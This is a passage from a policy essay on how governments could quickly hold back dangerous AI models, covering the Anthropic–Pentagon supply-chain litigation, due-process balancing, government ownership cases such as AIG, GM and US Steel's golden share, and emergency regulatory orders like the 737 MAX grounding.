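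The two rulings differ partly because they concerned different government actions. Lin considered a ban that extended to contractors' private dealings with Anthropic, while the D.C. Circuit considered only the Pentagon's own supply chain. MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reports that the government stressed to the appeals court that the designations were distinct actions under different statutes. But the judges also read similar facts differently. Lin found that the limits on military use existed only in the contract, and that a well-known refusal at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had involved the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Katsas put more weight on Anthropic's general practice of training restrictions into its models. Lin's account is more convincing on the technology, because it distinguishes the commercial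 model from the one the military used. Katsas has a better point about trust, since a customer can reasonably worry about a supplier that disputes, during an operation, what the contract allows.

Joel Thayer, writing for the America First Policy Institute, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin had given too little weight to the military's uncertainty. But Thayer, who also supported the government in the appeals court, agreed that invoking national security should not end judicial review.

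Review was faster in one court than in the other. Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions on March 26, 27 days after the first announcements. In Washington, Anthropic sued on March 9 and asked for a similar pause. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court refused on April 8, weighing a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against interference with the military during an active conflict. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the court agreed to speed up the case because it thought Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm.

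Even on the faster schedule, the D.C. Circuit took 200 days to rule. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) notes that on March 6 a Pentagon official ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days. That deadline fell on September 2, more than three weeks before the ruling. A win for Anthropic would have come too late to prevent the removal.

The litigation is not over. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing among other things that Hegseth had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided on the request by November 20, when Samuel Morse predicted that it would probably agree, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed earlier rulings for the executive branch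 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). In California, the government had appealed Lin's temporary order in April, and Axios expected it to appeal the August ruling too (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

### When the hearing can come afterwards

The two courts also disagreed about whether the government could act first and hear Anthropic later. The usual test comes from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), in which the Supreme Court told judges to weigh three considerations:

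- the private interest that the government's action affects
- the risk of a mistaken decision under the existing procedure, and how much additional safeguards would reduce it
- the public interest, including the cost and delay of those safeguards

George Eldridge lost his disability benefits without an oral hearing beforehand. The Supreme Court ruled against him because doctors' written reports settled most such cases and he could get a full hearing later. If he won that hearing, he would receive all the payments he had missed. An AI company that eventually gets a safety hold overturned usually cannot recover its lost sales, so it has a stronger claim to an early hearing.

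The Court struggled to measure the risk of error. Reviewers had overturned 58.6 percent of the decisions that claimants appealed after losing a first reconsideration, but only 3.3 percent of all decisions. A study of AI holds would face the same problem. Developers would mostly contest the holds they thought were wrong, so the share of contested holds that courts overturned would overstate how often officials made mistakes.

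Jerry Mashaw, a scholar of administrative law, objected in 1976 that the test counts only the accuracy and cost of decisions. A person may want a hearing even if it would almost never change the outcome, because it is degrading to lose something important without a chance to speak. This objection has less force for a corporation than for Eldridge, but an AI hold also affects employees and patients.

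American courts have long let officials act before a hearing when waiting would be dangerous. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), the city wanted to destroy 47 barrels of poultry that its inspectors considered rotten. The Supreme Court allowed this without a prior hearing because the owner could sue for damages afterwards. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Court upheld a law that let inspectors shut down a mine immediately if they found an imminent danger. The operator could ask for temporary relief and get an answer within five days.

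The later hearing has to come soon enough to be useful. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York's racing board had suspended a horse trainer for 15 days after his horse failed a drug test. The Supreme Court accepted the immediate suspension but objected to the timetable, which gave the board up to 30 days after a hearing to decide. The trainer could have served the whole suspension before anyone ruled on it. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Court allowed a bank regulator up to 90 days to rule on a bank president's suspension, partly because a grand jury had already indicted him. An AI developer could reasonably demand a faster decision if nobody outside the government had examined the evidence against its model.

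National security does not automatically justify acting first. Lin accepted that the government may freeze a suspected terrorist group's money without warning, because the group could otherwise move it. But she also relied on an August 2026 D.C. Circuit decision about Hesai, which the Pentagon had labeled a Chinese military company. That court required the same steps as in the Ralls wind farm case, and required them before the designation unless the government could show a specific need for speed. Lin found no such need in Anthropic's case, because the Pentagon controlled when it would install any future model.

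The D.C. Circuit's September ruling was more lenient. The statute in that case normally requires notice and a chance to respond but lets officials delay both when an urgent national security interest requires immediate action. The majority held that the Pentagon had satisfied due process by notifying Anthropic promptly and letting it contest the exclusion afterwards. Anthropic's (2026) brief in the case shows how loosely "promptly" can apply. The company received notice on March 4 but did not receive the formal determination, dated March 3, until March 19, ten days after it sued.

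The government has a much stronger case for acting before a hearing when a model could help someone make a pathogen and its launch is nine days away than it does in a contract dispute that has lasted for months. But the danger justifies only the immediate hold, not making the company wait months for a hearing afterwards.

### What the delay costs

The *Mathews* test does not specify how much weight judges should give each consideration. An example with invented numbers shows how the considerations interact. Officials propose a 180-day hold that can be lifted early. If they impose it immediately, there is a 40 percent chance that it is wrongful, meaning the model was safe enough to launch. A hearing would reduce that chance to 15 percent. Each day of a wrongful hold costs $30 million. Waiting 60 days for a hearing, with the model on sale, carries a 10 percent chance of an attack that does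 $10 billion of damage.

| Choice | Expected cost of wrongful holds | Expected harm while waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once, no review | 40% × 180 days × $30 million = $2.16 billion | None | $2.16 billion |
| Hold a hearing first | 15% × 180 days × $30 million = $810 million | 10% × $10 billion = $1 billion | $1.81 billion |
| Act at once, review after 10 days | 40% × 10 days × $30 million = $120 million, plus 15% × 170 days × $30 million = $765 million | None | $885 million |

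Imposing the hold at once and reviewing it after 10 days is by far the cheapest choice. It costs $1.275 billion less than acting without review, however dangerous the model is, because the hold begins on the same day either way. So even if the danger is too urgent for a hearing before the hold, that urgency is not a reason to refuse one afterwards.

Holding a hearing before acting is the best choice when the danger is small enough. It costs $810 million plus $10 billion times the chance of harm during the 60 days, while immediate action with later review costs $885 million. The two costs are equal when the chance of harm is 0.75 percent, which is an expected harm of $75 million. Holding the hearing first is slightly cheaper at 0.5 percent, when it costs $860 million, and slightly more expensive at 1 percent, when it costs $910 million.

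Each day of delay in the review adds $7.5 million to the expected cost, because a review reduces the chance of a wrongful hold by 25 percentage points and each day of a wrongful hold costs $30 million. If the review took 27 days, as Lin's temporary order did, immediate action would cost just over $1.01 billion, still far less than holding a hearing first. If it took 200 days, as the D.C. Circuit's ruling did, the hold would expire before the review ended, so the cost would be $2.16 billion, the same as with no review.

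The example assumes that a 10-day review is as accurate as a hearing after 60 days, which is optimistic for a technical dispute about biology. But even if the quick review left a 33 percent chance of a wrongful hold, acting first would cost about $1.80 billion, roughly as much as waiting for a hearing first.

It also assumes that a reviewer never lifts a justified hold. Of 100 proposed holds, 60 are justified, and the models in those cases account for all the harm. If the danger grows in proportion to time, releasing one of these models for the remaining 170 days would carry a 47 percent chance of the $10 billion attack. The reviewer would have to release about 27 of the 60 before the damage canceled out the savings from review. That many errors would be alarming, but a generalist judge facing a company's best experts might well make some.

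Other omissions are harder to put into numbers. Multiplying a chance by a dollar figure treats a 10 percent chance of losing $10 billion as equal to a certain loss of $1 billion, but many people would pay more than $1 billion to avoid that risk of catastrophe. The example also ignores the company's legal fees and the possibility that a rival releases a similar model during the hold. A small developer might run out of money within the first 10 days. If the developer would publish the model's weights during a 60-day wait, a hold after the hearing would come too late, and the estimate of $1 billion in expected harm would be too low.

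The error rates could also change with the procedure. An official who expects a judge to read the evidence in 10 days may check the test results more carefully, which would lower the 40 percent error rate before any review. Bagley worries that the same official may become too cautious and leave a dangerous model on the market. The example omits that harm because it counts only the holds that officials propose. An official who wants to punish a company may welcome the cost of $30 million a day, and would have reason to prolong the review.

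## What happened when governments used ownership to direct companies?

No government is known to have used its shares to hold back a dangerous AI model. The closest evidence comes from companies that governments rescued, let a foreign buyer take over, or wanted to watch more closely. In several of these cases, the government's power came mostly from something other than its shares.

### AIG and General Motors

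In September 2008 the insurer AIG was about to run out of cash. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York offered to lend it $85 billion in return for almost 80 percent of the company, and AIG's board accepted the same evening. Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson told the chief executive, Robert Willumstad, by phone that he would have to leave, and picked Edward Liddy to replace him.

The New York Fed then arranged for three trustees to hold the shares. Brown and Clowers (2009), in *Troubled Asset Relief Program*, testimony from Congress's audit agency, reported that the trust had 77.9 percent of the votes and that Treasury did not control it. Treasury and New York Fed employees could not be trustees. Brown and Clowers thought a trust could reduce conflicts of interest and political pressure but would remove most of the government's control. A government majority also did not guarantee that the company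 would do what officials wanted. Slides published by ECGI, a European research network on company law, quote a press report that AIG refused to sell businesses quickly at low prices, despite pressure from Fed and Treasury officials.

The government was a lender to General Motors before it became an owner. According to the Congressional Oversight Panel's *The Use of TARP Funds in the Support and Reorganization* (2009), the Bush administration agreed in December 2008 to lend GM $13.4 billion from the bank rescue fund, after a separate rescue bill failed in the Senate. In return, GM had to produce a plan showing that it could survive and repay the loan.

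The loan agreement also let Treasury approve or reject any unusual transaction above $100 million. Rattner (2009), a financier who helped lead the rescue, recalled in *Steven Rattner*, his account for Fortune, that GM's requests for approval arrived with almost no sound analysis behind them. Treasury thus learned how GM made decisions without having a seat on its board.

In mid-March 2009 GM's chief executive, Rick Wagoner, told Rattner that he wanted to stay for a few more years but would leave if that helped save the company. Rattner asked him to step aside on March 27, and he agreed, according to Lincoln Daily News (2009). The news was public two days later. Treasury still owned none of GM's common stock, so Rattner's request came from a lender, and GM was in no financial position to refuse. Emptywheel's *Rattner's Bailout* (2009) quotes him justifying the request on the grounds that the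 government was GM's "only source of fresh capital". Wagoner's departure is nevertheless probably the best-known example of Washington acting as a company's owner.

On March 30 the administration published its reasons for rejecting GM's plan. For example, GM had been losing 0.7 percent of the market a year but assumed it would lose only 0.3 percent. These were reasons for refusing the money, and they could be checked against sales figures. Rattner explained more fully why Wagoner had to leave, citing Wagoner's "friendly arrogance", in a magazine almost seven months later.

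GM got 60 days to write a tougher plan. It filed for bankruptcy on June 1, and on July 5 a judge approved the sale of its best assets to a new company. Treasury received 60.8 percent of the new GM and the right to choose ten of its thirteen directors. With the government's money, GM closed plants, cut its workforce, dropped three brands and reduced its debt, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of TARP Assistance in the Restructuring of General Motors*.

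Creditors had a real chance to object because the sale went through a court. At Chrysler, which the government rescued in the same way, three Indiana pension funds argued that the sale unlawfully favored other creditors. They lost in the bankruptcy court and the appeals court, and the Supreme Court refused to delay the sale, which closed 42 days after Chrysler's bankruptcy filing. Courts can evidently review a sale quickly when a company is losing money every day. But no court decided whether Treasury could lawfully spend a bank rescue fund on carmakers. The Congressional Oversight Panel called the question a matter of "considerable debate" and doubted that anyone would ever settle it.

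#### Treasury's policy of restraint

Treasury promised to use its shares sparingly. U.S. Treasury's *Fact Sheet* (2009) set out four principles:

- The government would sell its shares as soon as practicable.
- It could set conditions before giving exceptional help, including changes to the board.
- After that it would stay out of daily operations, and no government employee would sit on a board.
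- It would vote only on core matters, such as electing directors and approving mergers.

On certain other matters where a vote could not pass without Treasury, it would vote its shares in the same proportions as the other shareholders, so if they split 70 to 30, Treasury would too. Brown and Clowers noted, however, that until the new GM sold shares to the public, Treasury could vote as it liked, as long as it supported the directors nominated by Canada and by the trust that paid for retired workers' health care.

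The second principle allowed the government to steer companies a great deal, as long as it did so at the outset. GM had to make commercially reasonable efforts to keep American production at 90 percent or more of the level in its business plan. A Treasury official rejected the pay proposed for its top 25 executives and generally capped their cash salaries at $500,000. Ron Bloom, who led the auto team after Rattner left, told the Congressional Oversight Panel that the team had not been involved in decisions such as where to open a plant. Yet Treasury announced in its own fact sheet that GM would seek to build a small car in an idle American factory with union labor. An AI fund that promised to be just as passive could still impose most of its safety policy in the purchase agreement.

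Despite the promise, members of Congress complained to Treasury about GM and Chrysler's plans to close dealerships and asked it to intervene. The House voted in July 2009 to make the companies restore the dealers' contracts, but in December Congress instead gave the dealers a right to independent arbitration. The following year, the special inspector general for the rescue found that GM had sped up its closures after Treasury's team criticized the original pace as too slow. Treasury had treated the closures as part of a company's business plan, so the dealers, who had no part in its discussions with the company, got a hearing only after Congress intervened.

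The Congressional Oversight Panel asked Treasury to take "exceptional care" to explain its decisions. It complained that Treasury had cited several goals at different times, including saving jobs, avoiding a financial panic and getting the money back, and that this made it impossible to say whether the rescue of the carmakers had succeeded. It also recommended putting the companies' shares into an independent trust, but Treasury thought the bank rescue statute did not allow one.

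AIG's shareholders waited much longer for an answer from the courts than the carmakers' creditors did. Starr International, an investment company run by AIG's former chief executive Maurice Greenberg, sued in 2011 over the stake the government had taken in 2008. In 2015 a judge at the Court of Federal Claims ruled that the New York Fed had no authority to demand the shares, but awarded no damages because AIG would have gone bankrupt without the rescue. An appeals court threw out that ruling in 2017, holding that the claim belonged to AIG, whose board had already decided not to sue.

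### US Steel and the Granite City plant

Nippon Steel of Japan needed national security approval to buy US Steel, which was not asking the government for money. In June 2025 the two companies accepted a golden share as one of the conditions. The Harvard Law Review's comment on the deal, *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*, lists the decisions the government can veto, including reducing Nippon's promised $11 billion investment, moving the headquarters, transferring jobs abroad, buying competitors, and the "closure or idling" of existing plants. AIST's *Trump Appoints Two Commerce Officials to Oversee U.S. Steel Golden Share Agreement* (2025) adds changing the company's name. The government can also appoint one director. The share pays nothing, so the Treasury does not lose money when officials use it.

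US Steel's charter gives Donald Trump a personal veto while he is president, requiring written consent from him or his representative, according to The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government ‘Golden Share’*. Newsio's *Trump now wields sweeping veto power over U.S. Steel* (2025) reports that the power then passes to the Treasury and Commerce Departments, and that the charter does not mention future presidents. This could affect who can challenge a veto. The Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the president is not an agency under the Administrative Procedure Act, so the act would not cover a veto that Trump signed himself, but it might cover one from the Commerce Department in 2029.

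The first test came within three months, in early September 2025, when US Steel told about 800 workers at Granite City, Illinois, that the plant would stop processing slabs, the thick blocks of steel that mills roll into sheet. The Harvard comment states that these workers would soon be out of work, but the Associated Press's *Trump Blocks US Steel Plan to Stop Processing at Plant* (2025) reports that the company had promised not to lay them off or cut their pay.

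Paoli (2025), in *Trump is already wielding his 'golden share' authority at U.S. Steel*, gives the fullest account of what followed, relying on the Wall Street Journal's sources. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick phoned US Steel's chief executive, Dave Burritt, to say he would not allow the plant to stop and to warn that Trump would use the golden share. On television, Lutnick also mocked the idea of paying people at an idle plant as "nonsense". On September 19, about two weeks after the announcement, US Steel reversed its decision and said it would keep sending slabs to Granite City "indefinitely". The company said it had found a solution but did not explain what it was.

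The Harvard comment describes this as the government exercising its veto. A White House statement issued three days after the reversal more precisely credits "the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority". Because the threat was enough, neither side had to establish whether US Steel was complying with the agreement. US Steel could have argued that a plant with all its workers on full pay was neither closed nor idle. The United Steelworkers union accused the company of trying to "wiggle out" of its commitments, while the company insisted that it was complying with them in full.

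Burritt learned of the government's objection by phone and could presumably argue back, while the public learned of it through the press and Lutnick's television interview. The government published no decision explaining why national security required this plant to process slabs and held no hearing for the workers, the union or the customers. No court reviewed the threat. Nippon had bought the whole company, so there were no minority shareholders who might have sued over the cost of keeping the plant running.

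The reversal may also have cost U.S. Steel little. That December, the company announced in *U. S. Steel to Restart Granite City's Blast Furnace B* (2025) that it would start making steel at the plant again, and attributed the decision to customer demand. Manufacturing Dive (2025) put the hiring for the furnace at 400 people. If demand was already recovering in September, U.S. Steel might soon have changed course without Lutnick's threat. The timing and the White House's statement still make his threat the most likely reason for the reversal, which Newsday also attributed to White House pressure.

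#### Later uses of the golden share

Two months later, Trump used another of the share's powers, this time in writing. *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* (Trump, 2025) authorized William Kimmitt, an under secretary of commerce, to exercise the veto, and appointed David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, as the government's director. The Federal Register published the letter five days after its date, so anyone can look up who holds the veto, but the Register contains no record of the threat over Granite City. Shapiro's appointment departs from the 2009 policy, under which Treasury kept government employees off company boards.

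Neither the White House nor US Steel appears to have announced another veto or threat since then, but the share has still influenced the company's business. In September 2026 the steelworkers' union was negotiating new contracts with US Steel and its rival Cleveland-Cliffs, which together employ more than 20,000 of its members. Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026), reprinted from Bloomberg Law, quotes Alvin Velazquez, a law professor at Indiana University, who said the union started with job protections it would normally have to bargain for. Cleveland-Cliffs might have to match some of them to avoid a strike, although the government has no golden share in it.

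The union mainly worried that US Steel would shift work to non-union plants in the United States, a move the veto does not cover. Lee Howard Adler, a labor professor at Cornell, said the government's restrictions made the company calculate more carefully and slowed the talks. Even if the government can use its veto with one phone call, the veto can slow many decisions inside the company.

The national security agreement protects Granite City only until 2027 and US Steel's other plants until 2035. The share itself has no end date, according to the Harvard comment.

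### Special shares in Chinese technology companies

China has taken small stakes in parts of its largest internet companies. Officials call them special management shares, and rules for online news services have provided for them since 2017. In April 2021 a company owned by three state bodies bought 1 percent of Beijing ByteDance Technology for about 2 million yuan, or roughly $300,000. One of the three was a fund backed by the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates online content. Beijing ByteDance Technology is a subsidiary of the company that created TikTok, and it held licenses for Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and the news app Toutiao.

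The state's influence comes from its right to fill one of the subsidiary's three board seats, since 1 percent of the votes would normally be worthless in a dispute. It gave the seat to Wu Shugang, an official with a background at the Cyberspace Administration. The Financial Times reported in 2023 that the state's director had a say in the subsidiary's strategy, investments and senior appointments, and could choose who was in charge of checking content. ByteDance has said that the stake gives the state no rights over TikTok, which belongs to a different part of the group.

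The case of Weibo, a Chinese social network whose shares trade in New York, is better documented. Weibo told American investors that a state-backed company had bought 1 percent of its main Chinese operating company in 2020. The buyer could appoint one of three directors and veto certain content decisions and some future fundraising. The content veto is closer to AI safety control than anything in the American cases because it concerns what the product does.

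The public has little evidence of how the state uses these powers. No outsider has established whether Wu ever cast a decisive vote, how quickly he could stop a product, or whether he has any say over ByteDance's AI models. Even the purchase became widely known only when journalists reported it in August 2021, four months after it happened. Nobody asked users for their views, and there is no known court case about a decision by one of these directors. In Weibo's case, the public learned more from disclosures required by American securities law than from the Chinese state.

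It is also hard to say what the shares add. In April 2018, three years before the ByteDance purchase, China's broadcasting regulator ordered the company to shut down Neihan Duanzi, a popular app for jokes. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, apologized within a day and promised to increase the number of content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000. A government that can do this without owning any shares may want a director mainly for information, or to hear about a product before it becomes a problem. Knowing whether this is true would be useful for AI, but the secrecy around the boards makes it a guess.

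### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy home loans from banks and guarantee them against default. They were private companies when the housing crash pushed them towards collapse. GAO's *Financial Assistance* (2010) counts them among the companies in which the government became a shareholder, but the government controlled them mainly through conservatorship. Their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, put both companies into conservatorship on September 6, 2008. It took over the powers of their directors, officers and shareholders under a statute that Congress had passed five weeks earlier. Treasury then promised them money in exchange for senior preferred stock and the right to buy 79.9 percent of their ordinary shares for almost nothing.

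The government therefore had both control and most of the economic rights, split between two agencies. On August 17, 2012, the housing agency, acting for the companies, and Treasury, acting for itself, signed the change that stockholders challenged in *Perry Capital*. Investors call this change the net worth sweep. It replaced a fixed dividend of about $19 billion a year with nearly all of the companies' profits. In 2013, the first year under the new terms, Treasury received about $130 billion.

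Both companies had reported profits less than two weeks before the agreement. The government announced the change on the day it was signed, and it took effect the following January. Officials said the reason was that the companies had been borrowing from Treasury to pay Treasury its dividend. But they had not consulted the other shareholders, who could no longer vote the directors out.

Courts offered the investors little help for a long time. In *Collins v. Yellen* (2021), the Supreme Court applied the same limits on judicial review that had defeated them in *Perry Capital*, and agreed that the conservatorship statute blocked the claim that the agency had exceeded its powers. The Court said that such a conservator may act in the interests of the agency, and so of the public, even when that is not best for the company. Investors did better with an ordinary contract claim. In August 2023,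 eleven years after the sweep, a jury in Washington awarded them about $612 million for breach of the duty of good faith that contract law implies between a company and its shareholders.

#### When the housing agency asked the public

The housing agency sometimes asked for public comments even when it did not think it had to. In December 2013 it announced higher guarantee fees, which lenders pay to Fannie and Freddie and usually pass on to borrowers. A new director, Mel Watt, suspended the increase within weeks and in June 2014 asked the public what the fees should be. In April 2015 he decided to leave the average fee roughly where it was. In 2012 the agency had also asked for comments on charging higher fees in five states where foreclosures were especially slow and expensive.

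The agency resisted, however, when a court ordered it to consult the public. In 2010 it told Fannie and Freddie not to buy certain mortgages on homes with energy improvement loans. Local governments collect these loans through property taxes, and the loans get repaid before the mortgage. California and several local governments sued, and a federal judge ordered the agency to go through notice-and-comment rulemaking. In *County of Sonoma v. FHFA* (2013), the Ninth Circuit held that the decision was a conservator's business judgment that courts could not review. The agency then ended the rulemaking.

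A comment period might have caught a mistake in a fee announced in 2020. On August 12, Fannie and Freddie, with the agency's approval, announced a charge of 0.5 percent on most refinanced mortgages starting September 1, or $1,500 on a $300,000 loan. Lenders protested that they had already promised rates to customers whose loans would not close in time. Less than two weeks later, the agency postponed the charge until December and exempted loans below $125,000. The mistake was easy to fix because the charge had not yet taken effect and the people it affected could read about it.

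### Comparing the cases

| | AIG | General Motors | US Steel | ByteDance subsidiary | Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power held | Emergency loan, then a trust with 77.9 percent of votes | Rescue loans, then 60.8 percent of the shares | Golden share and one director | 1 percent and one of three directors | Conservatorship, preferred stock and rights to 79.9 percent of ordinary shares |
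| Main action | Replaced the chief executive | Replaced the chief executive, then restructured the company | Kept a plant processing slabs | None confirmed | Took nearly all profits |
| Time taken | About a day | Two days from request to news; 14 weeks from rejected plan to approved sale | About two weeks from the company's announcement | Unknown | In force four and a half months after signing |
| Notice | To the company, by phone | To the chief executive in person; to creditors through the court | To the company, by phone | Unknown | None before signing |
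| Reasons | General statement about the rescue | Published for rejecting the plan | No published decision | None known | Short public statement |
| Participation | The board | Creditors, in court | The chief executive, informally | Unknown | None for other shareholders |
| Review | Lawsuit that failed after six years | Bankruptcy court, within five weeks of filing | None | None known | Mostly barred; contract verdict after eleven years |

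Governments acted quickly in these cases, but rarely because they held shares. AIG and GM gave way because they needed cash that nobody else would lend, and the housing agency could give orders because a statute allowed it. US Steel is the only case in which a right attached to a share clearly produced a fast result. Even there, the officials who made the threat also set steel tariffs, on which the company's profits partly depend, so Burritt may have had reasons besides the share to stay on good terms with them.

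The three fastest decisions were also the least formal. Paulson, Rattner and Lutnick each got what they wanted by asking or warning, without having to cast a vote. Written agreements and court filings left a record that outsiders could examine, and sometimes added only a modest delay. The judge in GM's case heard objections to one of the largest industrial bankruptcies in American history and approved the sale in 34 days. That would be too slow for a launch nine days away, but it is quick compared with most rulemaking.

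A safety hold would require a government to make a healthy company less valuable, at least temporarily, because of a technical danger that the company may dispute. The largest gap in this evidence for AI safety is that no government did so in these cases. At AIG and GM, the government was trying to save companies that would otherwise have failed, so its financial interest and its public purpose mostly aligned. The profit sweep moved money to Treasury at the expense of other investors, which was politically easy. The threat to US Steel may have cost the company money, but it protected jobs in a named town, which politicians are usually willing to do. Stopping a model might attract less political support, because the people it protected might never learn that they had been in danger.

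The closest any of these companies came to a safety hold was on March 18, 2020, at the start of the coronavirus pandemic. The housing agency told Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to suspend foreclosures and evictions for at least 60 days on homes whose mortgages they backed. The order took effect at once, without a comment period, and made the companies bear costs to protect people who owned no part of them. The government gave the order despite its large financial stake in both companies. But its power to do so came from the conservatorship, so a shareholder with the same stake could not have done it alone. The danger was also widely known, and Congress enacted a similar suspension nine days later. An official who wanted to hold back an AI model because of a confidential test would have neither public awareness of the danger nor such quick support from Congress.

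## Can governments act quickly without owning the company?

Regulators have much faster tools than notice-and-comment rulemaking, which is the slowest way an American agency can act. The case for ownership relies on a comparison with that process, but in June 2026 the US government held back two companies' AI models within two weeks of each other without owning shares in either.

### How long rules take

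In 2009 GAO, Congress's audit agency, traced 16 federal rules from the start of work to the final text. They took about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. Public Citizen, a consumer group, later studied only economically significant rules, roughly those that cost or save at least $100 million a year. According to Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016), these took about two and a half years from their first appearance on the government's published agenda, and almost four at the Environmental Protection Agency. When an agency asked the public for ideas before drafting a rule, the average rose above four years, though agencies may do this mainly for the hardest subjects.

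Thomas McGarity, a law professor at the University of Texas, gave the best-known explanation of why agencies make rules slowly in 1992. He argued that rulemaking had "ossified" because judges had begun to demand a detailed answer to every serious objection, the White House had added its own review of costs and benefits, and Congress kept requiring further studies. Agencies protected themselves by compiling enormous records. They also started fewer rules, avoided revising old ones, and made policy through guidance documents that the public had no right to comment on. If McGarity was right, adding procedural requirements eventually leads officials to use tools that have none.

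Statistical studies have found little support for the theory that procedural requirements seriously slow federal rulemaking. Yackee and Yackee's *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012) examined federal rules from 1950 to 1990. Interior Department rules took longer after 1975 than before, according to the Washington Examiner's *Patience is still a virtue in the regulatory process*, but Yackee and Yackee thought the evidence for a serious, widespread problem was weak. Their *Delay in Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2012) extended the work to all federal agencies since 1983 and found no sign that procedure systematically hampered them. An older study by Neil Kerwin and Scott Furlong, described in The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012), looked at 150 EPA rules and found hardly any link between White House review and the time a rule took.

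Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, replied that agencies rarely meet the deadlines Congress sets for them, which is a reasonable test of whether they are slow. Johnson, in *Ossification's Demise?*, found that the EPA generally completed rules within one and a half to two years, and that the most demanding procedures added little time. But these figures cover only finished rules, and Johnson pointed out that they could look this good because the agency was avoiding rulemaking on its most contentious subjects.

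Both sides could be right about different rules. Most rules are routine, and agencies issue thousands of them a year without much trouble. A rule on which AI models a company may release would be expensive and bitterly contested, so Public Citizen's figure of two and a half years is probably a better guide to how long it would take than the Interior Department's record. Developers release new models every few months, and a test written for one generation could be useless by the time it became law.

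Agencies sometimes issue rules without consulting the public first. Using a random sample of 1,338 final rules from 2003 to 2010, GAO estimated that agencies had published about 35 percent of major rules and about 44 percent of other rules without first proposing them for comment. They usually cited good cause. Agencies often asked for comments afterwards, as they did for 77 of the 123 major rules in the sample published this way, but they did not always respond to them.

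AI may shorten the drafting of rules. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the Transportation Department planned to write rules with Google's Gemini and aimed to get from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. The White House may then take up to 90 days to review a significant proposal. The comment period commonly lasts 60 days, a second White House review can take another 90, and a major rule normally cannot take effect until 60 days after publication. With a 30-day draft, these steps can add up to 330 days, not counting the time officials need to read and answer the comments. White House reviews often finish early, and software can help sort comments, though it can also help opponents write many more.

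American regulators do not use ordinary rulemaking to deal with immediate dangers, though supporters of ownership are right that it cannot stop a launch planned for next week.

### Two emergency orders

On March 10, 2019, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing all 157 people on board. Another had crashed off Indonesia less than five months earlier. Three days after the Ethiopian crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered U.S. airlines to stop flying the plane and barred everyone else from flying it in U.S. airspace, effective immediately.

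The FAA could do this because federal aviation law lets its administrator issue orders at once, "with or without notice", when the administrator is "of the opinion that an emergency exists" that affects air safety and requires immediate action. Such orders are exempt from the Administrative Procedure Act's usual steps, but the agency must immediately begin a proceeding about the emergency, and anyone with a substantial interest has 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review the order. The FAA cited similarities between the Ethiopian crash and the earlier one, which outsiders could check against the satellite tracking and wreckage.

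An agency with the legal power to act immediately can still hesitate, for the same reasons as a board of directors. The FAA could have grounded the plane at once, but it took three days to decide. China grounded it on Monday and European regulators on Tuesday, and on Tuesday evening the FAA was still saying that it had no basis to do the same.

During the 20-month grounding that followed, the FAA proposed a set of repairs and took public comments for 45 days. It made the repairs mandatory when it let the planes fly again in November 2020. The emergency order dealt with the danger, and notice-and-comment rulemaking settled the permanent terms. The two procedures conflict less than the debate about ownership tends to assume.

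Mine inspectors have a narrower power that works even faster. Under the Mine Act of 1977, an inspector who finds an imminent danger must order everyone out of the affected part of the mine, except the people needed to fix the problem. No superior has to approve the order. A danger is imminent if it could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm before anyone can remove it. The inspector must describe the dangerous conditions in writing and define the area to be cleared, so a gas leak in one tunnel need not close the whole mine.

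The order binds the company as soon as it receives it. The company has 30 days to challenge it before an independent commission, which must promptly offer a hearing and publish findings of fact. The losing side can take the case to a federal appeals court. The miners' representatives can also apply to the commission, for instance to have an order reinstated after an inspector lifts it.

Workplace safety inspectors outside mining do not have this power. If they find an imminent danger in a factory, they must ask the owner to fix it, and if the owner refuses, the Labor Department has to petition a federal court. A judge can issue a temporary order without hearing from the owner, but only for up to five days. If the department arbitrarily refuses to go to court, a worker in danger can sue to make it act.

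### What an AI regulator would need

No American agency has an emergency power written for AI models. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, drafted one a couple of years ago in a model bill, which Mowshowitz summarizes in *RTFB*. The bill, which Congress did not take up, would have created an agency for frontier AI with emergency powers to deal with imminent threats. It also included monitoring of AI hardware and criminal penalties.

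The mining definition would transfer to AI fairly well. An official could stop a model if it might reasonably be expected to cause mass casualties before its developer could withdraw or repair it. A company can withdraw a model from its own servers in minutes, so the official would have to show that the harm could happen very quickly or that the company would not notice it. A model whose weights anyone can download cannot be withdrawn, so the test would depend almost entirely on how dangerous the model was.

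Getting the evidence is the harder part. A mine inspector can measure the gas in a tunnel, and the law requires at least four full inspections of every underground mine each year. An AI regulator would need a comparable right to see test results and try out models before launch. Otherwise, it would learn of a danger no sooner than the public. The statute, like a golden share, would also have to specify whether officials could stop a company from using a model internally or publishing its weights, as well as from selling it.

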